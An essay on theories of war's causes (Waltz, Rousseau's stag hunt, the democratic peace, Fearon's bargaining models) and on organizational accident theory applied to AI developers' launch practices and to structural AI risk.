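Researchers can answer part of this by fixing their criteria in advance and applying them to a country's institutions, regardless of what the country does later. There is a respectable case for not counting Germany in 1914 as a democracy, since its chancellor answered to the emperor and did not need majority support in the Reichstag. But Waltz cites the political scientist Christopher Layne, who argued that Germans had no less democratic control over foreign and military policy than the French or British. The classification matters because almost no wars have been fought between democracies, and counting Germany as one in 1914 would add several.

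Waltz also looked at cases where democracies nearly fought. Britain and France came close in 1898 over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, and he thinks worry about Germany held them back. The United States undermined Salvador Allende's elected government in Chile without openly using force, so the episode is not on any list of wars.

Waltz eventually conceded that democracies rarely fight each other, but added that the internal excellence of states is "a brittle basis of peace". He also worried that the spread of democracy might not reduce the total number of wars, because democracies fight at least their share of wars against other kinds of state. Both points are fair, but the statistics still show that democracies rarely fight each other. This supports a modest version of the second image, in which a state's internal character affects whom it fights. It does not establish whether a world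 made up entirely of democracies would stay at peace.

### How organizations produce accidents

Like states, companies and laboratories can harm outsiders because of how they work internally, but in their case often nobody inside wants the harm. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues call these dangers "organizational risks", and the best-known theories about them come from older industries.

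The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A minor fault stopped the pumps that fed water to the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve on the reactor opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A control room light suggested it had closed, because the light registered only the command to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Each fault would have been manageable alone, but nobody had planned for all of them together.

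In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and little chance to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the rest. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, so a small failure can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

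Perrow also thought that no way of organizing the staff could fully solve the problem. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is going on, but everyone also has to respond immediately in a prescribed way. The first requires decentralization and the second requires central control, and an organization cannot have both at once. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

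Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, noticed that some organizations run dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, where the crews are in their late teens and early twenties. These organizations had leaders who put safety first, plenty of backup equipment and people, constant training, and a habit of learning from small errors. They also shifted authority as needed. A carrier runs by strict rank most of the time, but even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations without asking a superior if they see something dangerous. This is more or less the combination of central and local control that Perrow considered impossible, though a carrier has some slack because it can send a plane around for another landing attempt.

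### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they seemed a hard case for Perrow. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. If its records still contained a series of close calls of the kind Perrow described, that would support his theory.

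Sagan found many close calls with nuclear weapons. On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the system wrongly, so the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off sounded instead. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they headed for the runway believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving toward the planes and flashing his lights.

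In another case, a safeguard created a danger. The air force kept a bomber flying near its base at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether the early-warning radar there was still standing. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the radar, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with the base and the bomber at the same time, as they would expect to in a Soviet attack.

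Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. He also thought both theories paid too little attention to politics inside organizations. Officers had careers and reputations to protect, so they tended to blame individual operators, keep embarrassing incidents secret, and report that the system had worked. An organization that does this will not learn much from its mistakes.

La Porte protested that Sagan had made a straw man of the high-reliability researchers, who had never claimed that good organization makes accidents impossible. Sagan also counts near misses as signs of danger, but one could equally count them as signs of safety, since someone caught the error each time. It would be hard, though, to credit the air force's procedures with the outcome at Volk Field, where the last barrier was a man with a car. A weakness of Perrow's theory is that any accident confirms it, while its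 defenders can always explain the absence of an accident by saying that we haven't waited long enough.

### Launches and the power to stop them

AI developers run systems that are complex in Perrow's sense, because nobody can fully predict what a large model will do in a new situation. How tightly coupled these systems are depends on how they are used. A person can think over a chatbot's bad advice before acting on it, but if an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) can run commands on other people's computers, it may do a lot of damage before anyone looks.

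David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned from the company after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that the problem was the culture more than any missing rule. Safety researchers call this production pressure. People get used to skipping checks because a delay visibly loses money, while a skipped check usually has no consequences.

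Robinson was especially critical of what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His example was OpenAI's breach of systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The carrier crews also learn by trial and error, but they try to learn from errors too small to sink the ship.

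His remedy was to run AI laboratories more like nuclear plants, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning before each release (reported in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Here he sides with the high-reliability researchers. Perrow would have been surprised by the choice of industry, since nuclear plants were his main example of systems that careful organization cannot make safe enough. Thule also shows that an extra layer of protection can add a new way for things to go wrong.

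OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also delayed the release of a model over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The delay is evidence that somebody at the company can stop a launch. It is also compatible with Robinson's account, because a company can halt for a danger it has noticed and still move too fast to notice others. Robinson was well placed to see how launches went, but he is one person, and colleagues who stayed may see the culture differently.

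The formal power to stop a release can also be weaker in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal control of the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board was leaving. The dispute was not over a particular release, but anyone who later considered stopping one would have remembered it. In 2024 OpenAI gave a safety committee of its board the authority to delay launches. Using that authority could lead employees to leave for a competitor, a risk that a sailor with similar authority on a carrier deck does not face.

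The most recent published comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026. Seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the areas. But even its results did not reassure the institute, which found that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with existential threats, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

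These grades show that developers differ in their internal practices, which a second image for AI requires. They are weaker evidence that the practices prevent harm, because major AI accidents are still too few to compare by company as scholars compare wars by type of government. Good practices inside a company do not control what its customers do. The reviewers criticized Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and maintained that a human had kept the final decision. If the report is right, explaining who chose the target requires examining a government's decisions.

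### Choosing a war and having an accident

Hobson's explanation of imperialism applies well to AI companies. He thought a few people collected the profits of empire while the whole country paid for it. Similarly, a company that launches early collects the revenue, while much of the harm from an accident may fall on strangers, such as the owners of a hacked server. These people resemble Kant's foot soldier because they would bear the harm but have no vote on the launch date.

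The resemblance is weaker here because the second image explains a decision, while an accident is something nobody chose. Wilson believed that the German government had chosen war because of the kind of government it was, and second-image reformers want to change who makes the decision or whose interests count. Nobody decided to melt the core at Three Mile Island. People in an organization choose the schedule, the number of inspectors and how much risk to accept, and the accident is an unwanted result of those choices.

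So better motives do less to prevent accidents in a company than to prevent wars between states. If every government sincerely preferred peace to anything it could gain by fighting, there would be fewer wars, even if Waltz is right that fear would still cause some. A laboratory whose staff sincerely wanted to avoid accidents could still have them, because the staff may not know that a valve is closed. To prevent accidents, the laboratory also needs people who can find faults, who dare to report them, and who have the authority to act on them.

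In another respect, reform is easier for a company than for a state. The democratic peace holds between pairs of democracies, so a country that becomes democratic gets little protection from it if its neighbors are dictatorships. A developer that checks its systems more carefully, however, will have fewer accidents of its own whatever its competitors do. Waltz's objection still applies if one careless developer can cause a disaster for everybody. It is then not enough for most developers to be careful, because everyone's safety depends on all of them staying careful for as long as they build such systems.

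### The second image reversed

*The Second Image Reversed*, a 1978 article by the political scientist Peter Gourevitch, argues that the international system also helps to shape the internal character of states, through both military pressure and the world economy. One of his sources, the German historian Otto Hintze, had compared Britain with Prussia. Because Britain was an island, it could defend itself with a navy, which was of little use for intimidating its own subjects, so Parliament kept its power. Prussia had open borders and needed a large standing army, and the monarchy grew strong along with it. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had made a similar argument about industry. Countries that industrialized late had to catch up with Britain, so they relied more on large banks and on the state.

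The idea is older than Gourevitch's name for it. Waltz traces it to Aristotle, who thought that the way a state organizes its army may shape its politics (p. 124), and to Kant, who held that a state could not establish a proper constitution at home until states had put their relations with one another in order. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to bring about peace by establishing Kant's republics, since the republics may require peace first. It also complicates the statistics, because if safe countries find it easier to become democratic, part of the correlation between democracy and peace is due to peace promoting democracy.

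OpenAI's history fits Gourevitch's argument. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, partly so that it would not have to earn a return for investors. By 2019 they had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computers and staff to keep up at the frontier, so they created a company that could take investors' money. Robinson's complaint about the sprint from launch to launch concerns OpenAI's internal culture, but new managers would have the same reasons to sprint, because they would still have investors to satisfy and rivals about to release their own models.

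Leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols by July 2026, according to a third-party review reported in Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A change at a single company would suggest an internal cause, but when several companies with different founders and rules move the same way, a common outside cause becomes more likely. Competition is the obvious candidate, though the companies also copy one another and want contracts from the same governments.

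Gourevitch warned against taking the reversal too far. Outside pressure usually leaves a country more than one way to respond, and domestic politics determines which one it chooses. Companies also have some choice. Anthropic and the developers ranked below it compete for the same customers, engineers and chips, but the seven experts still found differences between them.

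## Anarchy as the permissive cause of war

Gourevitch studied how outside pressure changes states internally. In Waltz's third image, the same pressure can lead to war even among states that it doesn't change and that nobody would call bad. Waltz took the idea mainly from Rousseau, who begins his explanation of conflict with the example of a hunt.

### Five hunters and a hare

Five men who can barely speak, and who usually find food alone, happen to meet when they are all hungry. A fifth of a stag would satisfy each man, so they agree to trap one together. Then a hare comes within reach of one of them. The hare would satisfy him too, so he grabs it, and the stag escapes (pp. 167–168).

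Spinoza would have blamed the man's passions, and Waltz partly agrees. The man was hungry, and he should have reasoned that he would eat better in the long run if everyone learned that agreements hold. But he could also reason that if he ignored the hare, the man next to him might chase it, leaving him with only "food for thought on the folly of being loyal" (p. 169). Rousseau therefore declines to call the man's act either rational or irrational (p. 170).

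The hunters can be sure of the stag only if they see their interests in the same way, choose the same method, agree at once on what to do when something unexpected happens, and can rely completely on one another to stick to the plan. Perfectly rational people might manage all this, but nobody lives in a world made up of such people, so Waltz calls the idea that irrationality causes all our troubles "as true as it is irrelevant" (p. 170).

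In his telling, a hare feeds a man as well as his share of the stag. A hunter who takes the hare gives up nothing that day and is certain of his dinner, so only the thought of later hunts could keep him at his post. Game theorists later made a share of the stag worth more than a hare, so the hunter's choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 1 and a hare is worth 0.5, that every hunter has a hare within reach, and that each of the other four will stay at his post with probability q, independently of the rest. A hunter who stays eats only if all four of the others stay, which happens with probability q × q × q × q, or q⁴. Staying is the better choice only if

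q⁴ > 0.5, which means that q must be greater than about 0.84.

If each of the hunter's four companions is 80 percent likely to stay, all four will stay only 41 percent of the time, so he should take the hare. The others can make the same calculation about him. With one companion, he would need to be just over 50 percent sure that the companion would stay, while with nine he would need to be about 93 percent sure of each. As the value of the hare approaches that of a share of the stag, he needs to be almost certain that the others will stay, which is Waltz's case.

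This version of the game has two stable outcomes. Either everyone stays or everyone leaves, because no man gains by doing the opposite of what he expects the others to do. The same five men, with the same appetites, can end up in either situation. A chief who punished deserters would deter a man who was about to leave and give the other four less reason to worry that he would.

### From hunters to states

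Unlike a hunter, a state consists of millions of people who disagree, and Waltz admits that speaking of a state as acting does violence to common sense (pp. 175–176). He answers that foreign policy sometimes requires a single choice, since a country must either declare war or not. Dissenters go along because they lack the power to change the decision, or because loyalty and interest persuade them to accept it for now (p. 178). Even an infantryman who would rather be elsewhere keeps shooting (p. 179). After 1945 the United States soon cooperated with the leaders and peoples of countries it had just fought, which would be hard to explain if personal hatred had driven the war (p. 180).

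Even a very good government represents only its own people. Rousseau thought that a well-governed republic might still enter an unjust war (pp. 181–182). All its citizens may want its policy, but foreigners will see it as one party's demand. Similarly, in the stag hunt, taking the hare made sense to the man who ate it but looked like treachery to the other four hunters (p. 183).

States that want the same thing can still go to war. When asked what differences explained his constant wars with Charles V, Francis I of France supposedly answered that there were none, because they both wanted control of Italy (pp. 187–188).

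Rousseau thought that fear makes matters worse. Everyone would be better off at peace, but because nobody is guaranteed it, each state is anxious to start a war at a time that suits it, before a neighbor does. He concluded that many offensive wars are "unjust precautions" by which the attacker tries to protect what it already has (p. 180). The states of Europe were especially prone to this because they were so close together that none could move without jarring the others (p. 183).

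Waltz notices a gap in this argument, since the lack of automatic harmony under anarchy does not obviously imply that war is inevitable (p. 186). The hunters who lose their stag go hungry, but they don't have to kill each other. In his next chapter, he argues that peaceful countries are obliged to arm when some countries are willing to use force to get their way and no authority can stop them (p. 187). He sums up Rousseau's answer as the claim that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it" (p. 188).

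### The bank robber

Waltz uses bank robbery to explain how the absence of something can be a cause (pp. 231–232). Wanting a million dollars does not cause him to rob a bank, but if banks were easier to rob, the same desire would lead to many more robberies. A particular man becomes a robber because he wants money, has little respect for social proprieties and is fairly bold. If the obstacles are high enough, however, nine out of ten would-be robbers will live peacefully in legitimate trades. Anyone who learns that the police have become weaker can predict more robberies without knowing who will commit them.

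The robber's greed and boldness are efficient causes, and weak policing is the permissive cause because it lets them have their effect. In international politics, an efficient cause is the immediate act or motive that brings about a particular war. Waltz places all such causes in the first and second images, because every war starts with something that individuals or states do (p. 232). He was unsure whether a permissive condition should count as a cause, and wrote that if we call the international framework a cause at all, we should specify that it is a permissive or underlying one (p. 232).

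The kind of cause to look for depends on the question. To explain why one state attacked another in a given year, one has to study their location, size, power, interests, governments and history (p. 232). Explaining why wars have kept happening for thousands of years, among states of every description, requires an answer that does not depend on those details. Waltz still made this distinction almost thirty years later, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). He pointed out that tribes, petty principalities, empires and street gangs all fight, so the explanation is unlikely to lie in anything peculiar to one sort of organization.

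Waltz wrote that differences among leaders and governments are "indeed crucial" in making and breaking periods of peace (p. 232), though his readers sometimes conclude that he thought such differences hardly matter.

### Wars of desire and wars of fear

Waltz then describes two imaginary wars (p. 234). In one, state A has something that state B wants. As in the bank robbery example, B's desire is the efficient cause of the war, and the permissive cause is that nothing prevents B from taking the risk.

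In the other war, A attacks B, though it need not want anything B has. A fears that B is growing stronger and may be too strong to cut down in ten years, when nobody would protect A from it. Here the permissive cause, anarchy, produces the efficient cause, A's fear. A world police force would restrain a greedy state, which might remain as greedy as before, but it would remove much of a frightened state's reason to be afraid.

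Under anarchy, a state may also start a war because it fears what a rival might do to it later, whereas a bank robber has no such fear of the bank. Anarchy can therefore supply a motive for war as well as remove an obstacle to it. Political scientists call it a preventive war when a state attacks to stop a rival from growing stronger, and a preemptive war when it attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon.

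Preventive motives help explain why states fight over trifles. Cobden said in 1849 that it was almost impossible to tell what any war of the previous hundred years had been about. The writer A. A. Milne said that ten million men died in the First World War because Austria-Hungary wanted to avenge an archduke (p. 234). If that had been the only cause, nearly any settlement would have been better than fighting. Waltz prefers Churchill's view that small matters are symptoms of a dangerous disease (p. 235). On this view, even if diplomats had settled the quarrel over the archduke, the powers could have remained just as afraid of one another.

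Waltz also doubted that terrible weapons would end war by themselves. Alfred Nobel had expected dynamite to do so, and Benjamin Franklin had expected it of the lighter-than-air balloon (p. 235). After the Second World War, some Americans wanted to drop the atomic bomb on the likely opponent in a future war before that opponent could build its own (p. 236). The United States could have done this until the Soviet test of 1949 but did not. Both a preventive motive and the lack of a world police force existed then, so the two together are not enough to produce a war.

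### A constant cause

Waltz's argument about 1910 and 1914 counts against anarchy as much as against human nature, and Pechlivanis objects that Waltz judged his preferred explanation less strictly than its rivals. He compares saying that wars occur because nothing prevents them to saying that a sick man died from not taking medicine, when the illness killed him.

Waltz can answer that he used anarchy only to explain why wars recur. But a follower of Augustine could say the same of original sin, which is also a constant, so this answer gives no reason to prefer anarchy as the explanation.

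The example of the sick man suggests a better defense. If people with the same illness die in one village but recover in the next, a doctor should check whether only the second village has a pharmacy. Human nature is presumably the same within states and between them, but government exists only within them. Neighbors in a well-run country rarely fight to the death over a fence, while states have fought over borders throughout their history. So the presence of government varies from one setting to another, even though anarchy among states is constant over time.

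The comparison is rough, because civil wars break out under governments, and some have killed more people than most wars between states. One can reply that a government in a civil war has lost the power to protect people and enforce agreements, so anarchy has partly returned. This is often true, but if every violent place counts as anarchic because it is violent, the claim that anarchy explains violence becomes true by definition. Waltz objected to this kind of redefinition when socialists used it.

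In his later work, Waltz paired anarchy with another part of the international system's structure, the number of great powers, which, unlike anarchy, changes over time. When there are five or so great powers, they depend on their allies. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. When there are only two, each can risk displeasing its allies. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956 without American approval, the United States opposed them and put financial pressure on Britain, which it could do because its own safety did not depend on theirs.

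Waltz also thought that five powers are likely to miscalculate, since none can be sure who will oppose it, while two powers are likely to overreact to each other. He considered overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it wastes money on weapons and leads to limited wars. This may help explain why the great powers fought two enormous wars in the first half of the twentieth century and none in the second. But the Cold War is the only clear modern case of a world with two great powers, and both had nuclear weapons for most of it, which could explain their caution just as well. The number of great powers was the same in 1910 as in 1914, so the original objection still applies to those two years.

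### Other things that fail to prevent war

In *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), Hidemi Suganami finds several conceptual and logical errors in Waltz's reasoning. One of his objections, as Pechlivanis reports it, concerns the word "nothing" in Waltz's claim that wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them. If wars occur because something is missing, supplying it ought to make war impossible. Suganami calls the missing item an "anti-war device" and argues that there could not be one, since even a world state could have a civil war.

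The bank example suggests a weaker claim than "There is nothing to prevent it", and one that is easier to defend. Police forces do not make robbery impossible, and Waltz credits strong obstacles with stopping only nine would-be robbers out of ten. On this reading, anarchy permits war by making it more likely, and an authority above states would not have to be infallible to matter.

Suganami also asked why Waltz looks only at the international system for the missing safeguard against war. People have no inborn mechanism that reliably stops them from killing one another, and most governments have no internal check that would rule out an attack on a neighbor. If the lack of a world authority is a permissive cause of war, these other absences should count as permissive causes too. *Questioning Kenneth N. Waltz (1924-2013)* (Humphreys and Suganami, 2015) repeats the point in a comic dialogue in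 which two academics examine the young Waltz on his doctoral thesis. One of them wonders why the absence of anything to prevent war should be a quality of the international system and not, say, of human nature, and the fictional Waltz has nothing to add.

Waltz's own example supports Suganami. Waltz lists disrespect for social proprieties among the things that cause a man to rob a bank, but disrespect is the absence of a restraint, one that would keep a scrupulous man from robbing even an unguarded bank. The distinction between efficient and permissive causes therefore does not fully match the distinction between causes inside people or states and causes outside them.

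A conscience and a police force do not have quite the same effect. In the stag hunt, a hunter's conscience may keep him at his post, but the other four cannot see it, so they still have a reason to leave theirs. If all five know that somebody will punish deserters, the threat restrains anyone who is tempted and reassures the rest, even if they know nothing about each other's character. Anarchy, the absence of such an outside authority, therefore has a special role in wars of fear. I can find no such difference in wars of desire, since a state that leaves its neighbor's province alone out of shame is as peaceful as one that does so out of fear of the police.

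Humphreys and Suganami also object that something can be possible without ever happening again. A family may leave its house unlocked for decades and never be burgled. To conclude from the possibility of war that it will recur, Waltz needs to assume that occasions for war keep arising. They need not be frequent. If the chance of a great war is 2 percent each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. But the yearly chance depends on quarrels, ambitions and fears, and if these steadily weakened, a lasting peace under anarchy would be conceivable.

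### Cops without robbers

Randall Schweller, another realist, argued in 1996 that anarchy and the wish to survive cannot explain why states threaten one another. If all states wanted only to be safe, there would be "a world of all cops and no robbers" (quoted in Pechlivanis). For threats to arise, some state must want what belongs to others, or the others must at least think that one might.

This is consistent with *Man, the State, and War*, where Waltz himself requires that some countries be willing to use force. It is a stronger objection to his 1988 article, where he claims that a state of war, in which fighting may break out at any time, will exist even if every state seeks only its own safety.

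His reasoning relies on what John Herz named the security dilemma. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbors usually become less safe, because they cannot be sure what the weapons are for. They arm in response, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis adds in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that without an international sovereign, even states satisfied with what they have struggle to reach shared goals. Cooperating benefits a state if the others cooperate too but may be disastrous if they don't, much as it was for the hunters.

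An imaginary predatory state may therefore do as much harm as a real one. Suppose that a state has ten neighbors and thinks each has a 5 percent chance of being a predator. The chance that at least one is a predator is then about 40 percent, and a prudent government would arm, even if all ten are in fact harmless. Schweller allows for this when he writes that the possibility of predatory states triggers security dilemmas, so he and Waltz disagree less than the line about cops suggests. But the 5 percent estimate most likely comes from experience of states that really were predators. If there had never been any, it is hard to see why the fear would last.

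Clarkson draws a related conclusion from his study of Rousseau, that anarchy became dangerous only when people had learned to be anxious about the future. He lists four conditions for a security dilemma: anarchy, weapons that can be used to attack, a desire to survive, and uncertainty about what others intend. Rousseau's earliest people lived under anarchy and could hurt one another, but they had no language and little sense of time, so it did not occur to them to worry about what a stranger might do next year.

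### What states make of anarchy

In 1992 Alexander Wendt wrote that "anarchy is what states make of it", meaning that the lack of a common government does not by itself determine how states treat one another. His *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) distinguishes three "cultures of anarchy", named after Hobbes, Locke and Kant, in which states see one another as enemies, rivals or friends respectively. Rivals may fight but accept each other's right to exist, while friends expect to settle their disputes without fighting. Wendt thinks states can move from one culture to another when they depend on each other, face a common fate, become more alike, or learn to restrain themselves.

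No higher authority governs the United States and Canada, and the United States could easily defeat Canada in a war. In 1930 the American army had a plan for invading Canada if war broke out with Britain. Today Canadians do not fortify the border, mostly because the two countries' expectations of each other have changed. Their relative power did not change enough to explain this, and there is still no court that could stop an invasion.

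Waltz's best reply is his point that nobody can count on good states to stay good. In 2025 President Donald Trump said repeatedly that Canada should become the fifty-first state. The United States did not invade, but many Canadians who had taken American friendship for granted began to wonder how long it would last.

These views contradict each other less than their slogans suggest. Anarchy permits war but doesn't determine how often states will fight, so states can remain friends under it for generations. The dispute is about whether states can ever trust their friends enough to stop guarding against a change in the relationship. Canada's undefended border with the United States is evidence that some have come close. It would take many more such cases to show that all the great powers could do the same at once.

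### Why states do not bargain

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) quotes Waltz's remark that there is nothing to prevent war and finds it insufficient to explain why wars happen. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war between them would end, they could agree on a similar result now and save the lives and money they would lose by fighting. The absence of a police force leaves them free to fight, but it does not explain why they would choose war over such a settlement.

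Imagine that states A and B both want a piece of territory, and that the winner of a war would take all of it. A has a 60 percent chance of victory, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 10 percent of the territory. By fighting, A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 percent on average, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30 percent. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 percent is therefore better than war for both of them. If p is A's chance of winning and the costs are c_A and c_B, A's share can lie anywhere between

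p − c_A and p + c_B.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A change in relative strength alone moves the range without shrinking it. If A's chance of winning rose to 80 percent, the range would run from 70 to 90 percent. B would get less, but both would still prefer a bargain to a war.

The result holds only if governments do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks nearly everything is divisible in principle, because states can add money to a deal, link one dispute to another or take turns. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne reign in alternate years, but Fearon thinks custom and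 domestic politics ruled this out rather than anything about the throne itself.

Secrets are a more serious obstacle. Each government knows things about its own army and resolve that the other does not, and it has a reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. If A and B were both certain of victory, each would hold out for at least 90 percent of the territory, and no split could satisfy them. Talking may not help, because a weak state would also claim to be strong. This is a good explanation of many wars, but anarchy plays only a small part in it, since labor strikes happen for similar reasons in countries with good governments.

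### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon gives anarchy a larger role when he considers bargains that both sides want but neither can trust the other to keep. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. With an effective sheriff, they could agree to leave each other alone, but without one, neither can believe the other's promise.

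Something similar can happen between states when striking first is a great advantage. Suppose that A would win 65 percent of the time if it attacked first, but only 40 percent of the time if B did, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10 percent of the territory. A would then attack unless it had at least 65 − 10 = 55 percent of the territory. B, which would win 60 percent of the time if it struck first, would need at least 50 percent. Together they need 105 percent, so any peaceful division gives at least one of them a reason to attack, even though many divisions would leave both better off than war. Fearon doubts that this fully describes a real case. The European powers, for example, had the same weapons in July 1914 as in the preceding years of peace. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other causes of war more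 dangerous.

Fearon dismisses the stag hunt. He thinks that two states could simply talk it over if each would attack only because it expected the other to. This is a fair objection when the stag is worth more than the hare, since hunters who all prefer the stag have little reason to deceive one another. It is weaker against Waltz's version, in which a hunter can eat just as well on his own, so he may sincerely promise to stay and still grab a hare that runs past.

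The commitment problem that matters most for Waltz arises when one state is growing stronger. Fearon shows how this can lead to a preventive war between governments that understand each other's motives perfectly. Suppose that a disputed province yields an income of 1 each year, and that both states value each future year's income at 10 percent less than the previous year's, so that all the income, forever, is worth 10 today. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war this year, but an 80 percent chance from next year on. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the province for good.

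If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, and the rising state can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. They would both do better by agreeing to split the income forever, with 60 percent for the declining state and 40 percent for the rising one, since those shares are worth 6 and 4. But next year the rising state will be able to demand 90 percent. The declining state will give in, because fighting at that point would bring it only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and a tenth of the income is worth exactly that. The most the rising state can offer in the meantime is all of this year's income. So if the declining state waits, it gets at best

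1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9,

against the 5 it can expect from attacking at once. It attacks, even though both sides know of a settlement that they would prefer.

In Fearon's general formula, p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's (0.9 in the example). If the states cannot make binding promises, the declining state attacks whenever

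δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The speed of the change matters. If the rising state's chance of winning increased from 40 percent to only 44 percent, the declining state could get up to 5.14 by waiting, slightly more than the 5 it could get from war, so this year's income would be enough to persuade it not to fight.

Neither state in this example is mistaken, unusually wicked or keeping secrets. An authority that could hold the rising state to its promise would make the war unnecessary. Anarchy therefore prevents a particular bargain that both sides want, which is more precise than Waltz's remark that nothing prevents war. The example does not fully answer Schweller's objection, since both states want as much of the province as they can get. But ordinary self-interest is enough to produce the war without a leader like Hitler.

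In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack by that rival, as the usual account holds. He thinks this fits the Gulf War of 1991 well. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to demand a great deal.

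Robert Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, preemptive attacks, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. At Munich in 1938, for example, Hitler demanded a part of Czechoslovakia that contained most of its border fortifications. Once he had it, the Czechs could not resist another demand, so his promise not to make one had very little credibility.

These arguments also offer a reply to the objection that anarchy never changes. Power does change, sometimes quickly, and anarchy makes quick changes dangerous. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The claim is sweeping, and historians still disagree about how far it applies to 1914. But that summer, German generals expected Russia to finish enlarging its army and western railways by about 1917,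 a deadline that had not been in sight in 1910, and some of them argued that if war had to come, it should come soon.

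## How far structural AI risk resembles international anarchy

In 1914, Russia's railways worried the German generals who wanted war sooner rather than later. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use this example to show how a technology can contribute to a disaster by changing the choices that governments face. They ask two questions about structure, which are how AI might change people's environment and incentives, and how the existing environment and incentives affect what people do with AI.

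### Railways and submarines

In 1914 the continental powers planned to send millions of men to the front by train. Thousands of trains had to share the same lines and bridges, so military staffs worked out the timetables long in advance, and a change to one part could disrupt the rest. A government that only wanted to call up a few divisions as a warning might have no timetable for doing so. Waiting was also dangerous, because a neighbor that started first would be ready first. A step one government took to protect itself could therefore look to the others like preparation for an attack, and they had only days to respond.

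It is less certain how rigid the timetables were. On August 1, Wilhelm II briefly hoped that Britain would keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that it was impossible. After the war Hermann von Staab, the general who had run the railway section, published a book arguing that he could have moved four of the seven western armies to the east within two weeks. If he was right, some of the blame belongs to the general staff, which had stopped preparing a separate eastern plan in 1913, and that would be a second-image cause. Europe also had its railways in 1910, so by Waltz's test they cannot by themselves explain why war came in 1914.

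Zwetsloot and Dafoe pair the railways with an AI example about nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with the weapons that survive a surprise attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide this because they are hard to find, but an enemy might be able to track them by using AI to collect and process more data. A government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would then be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if the war involved no AI systems.

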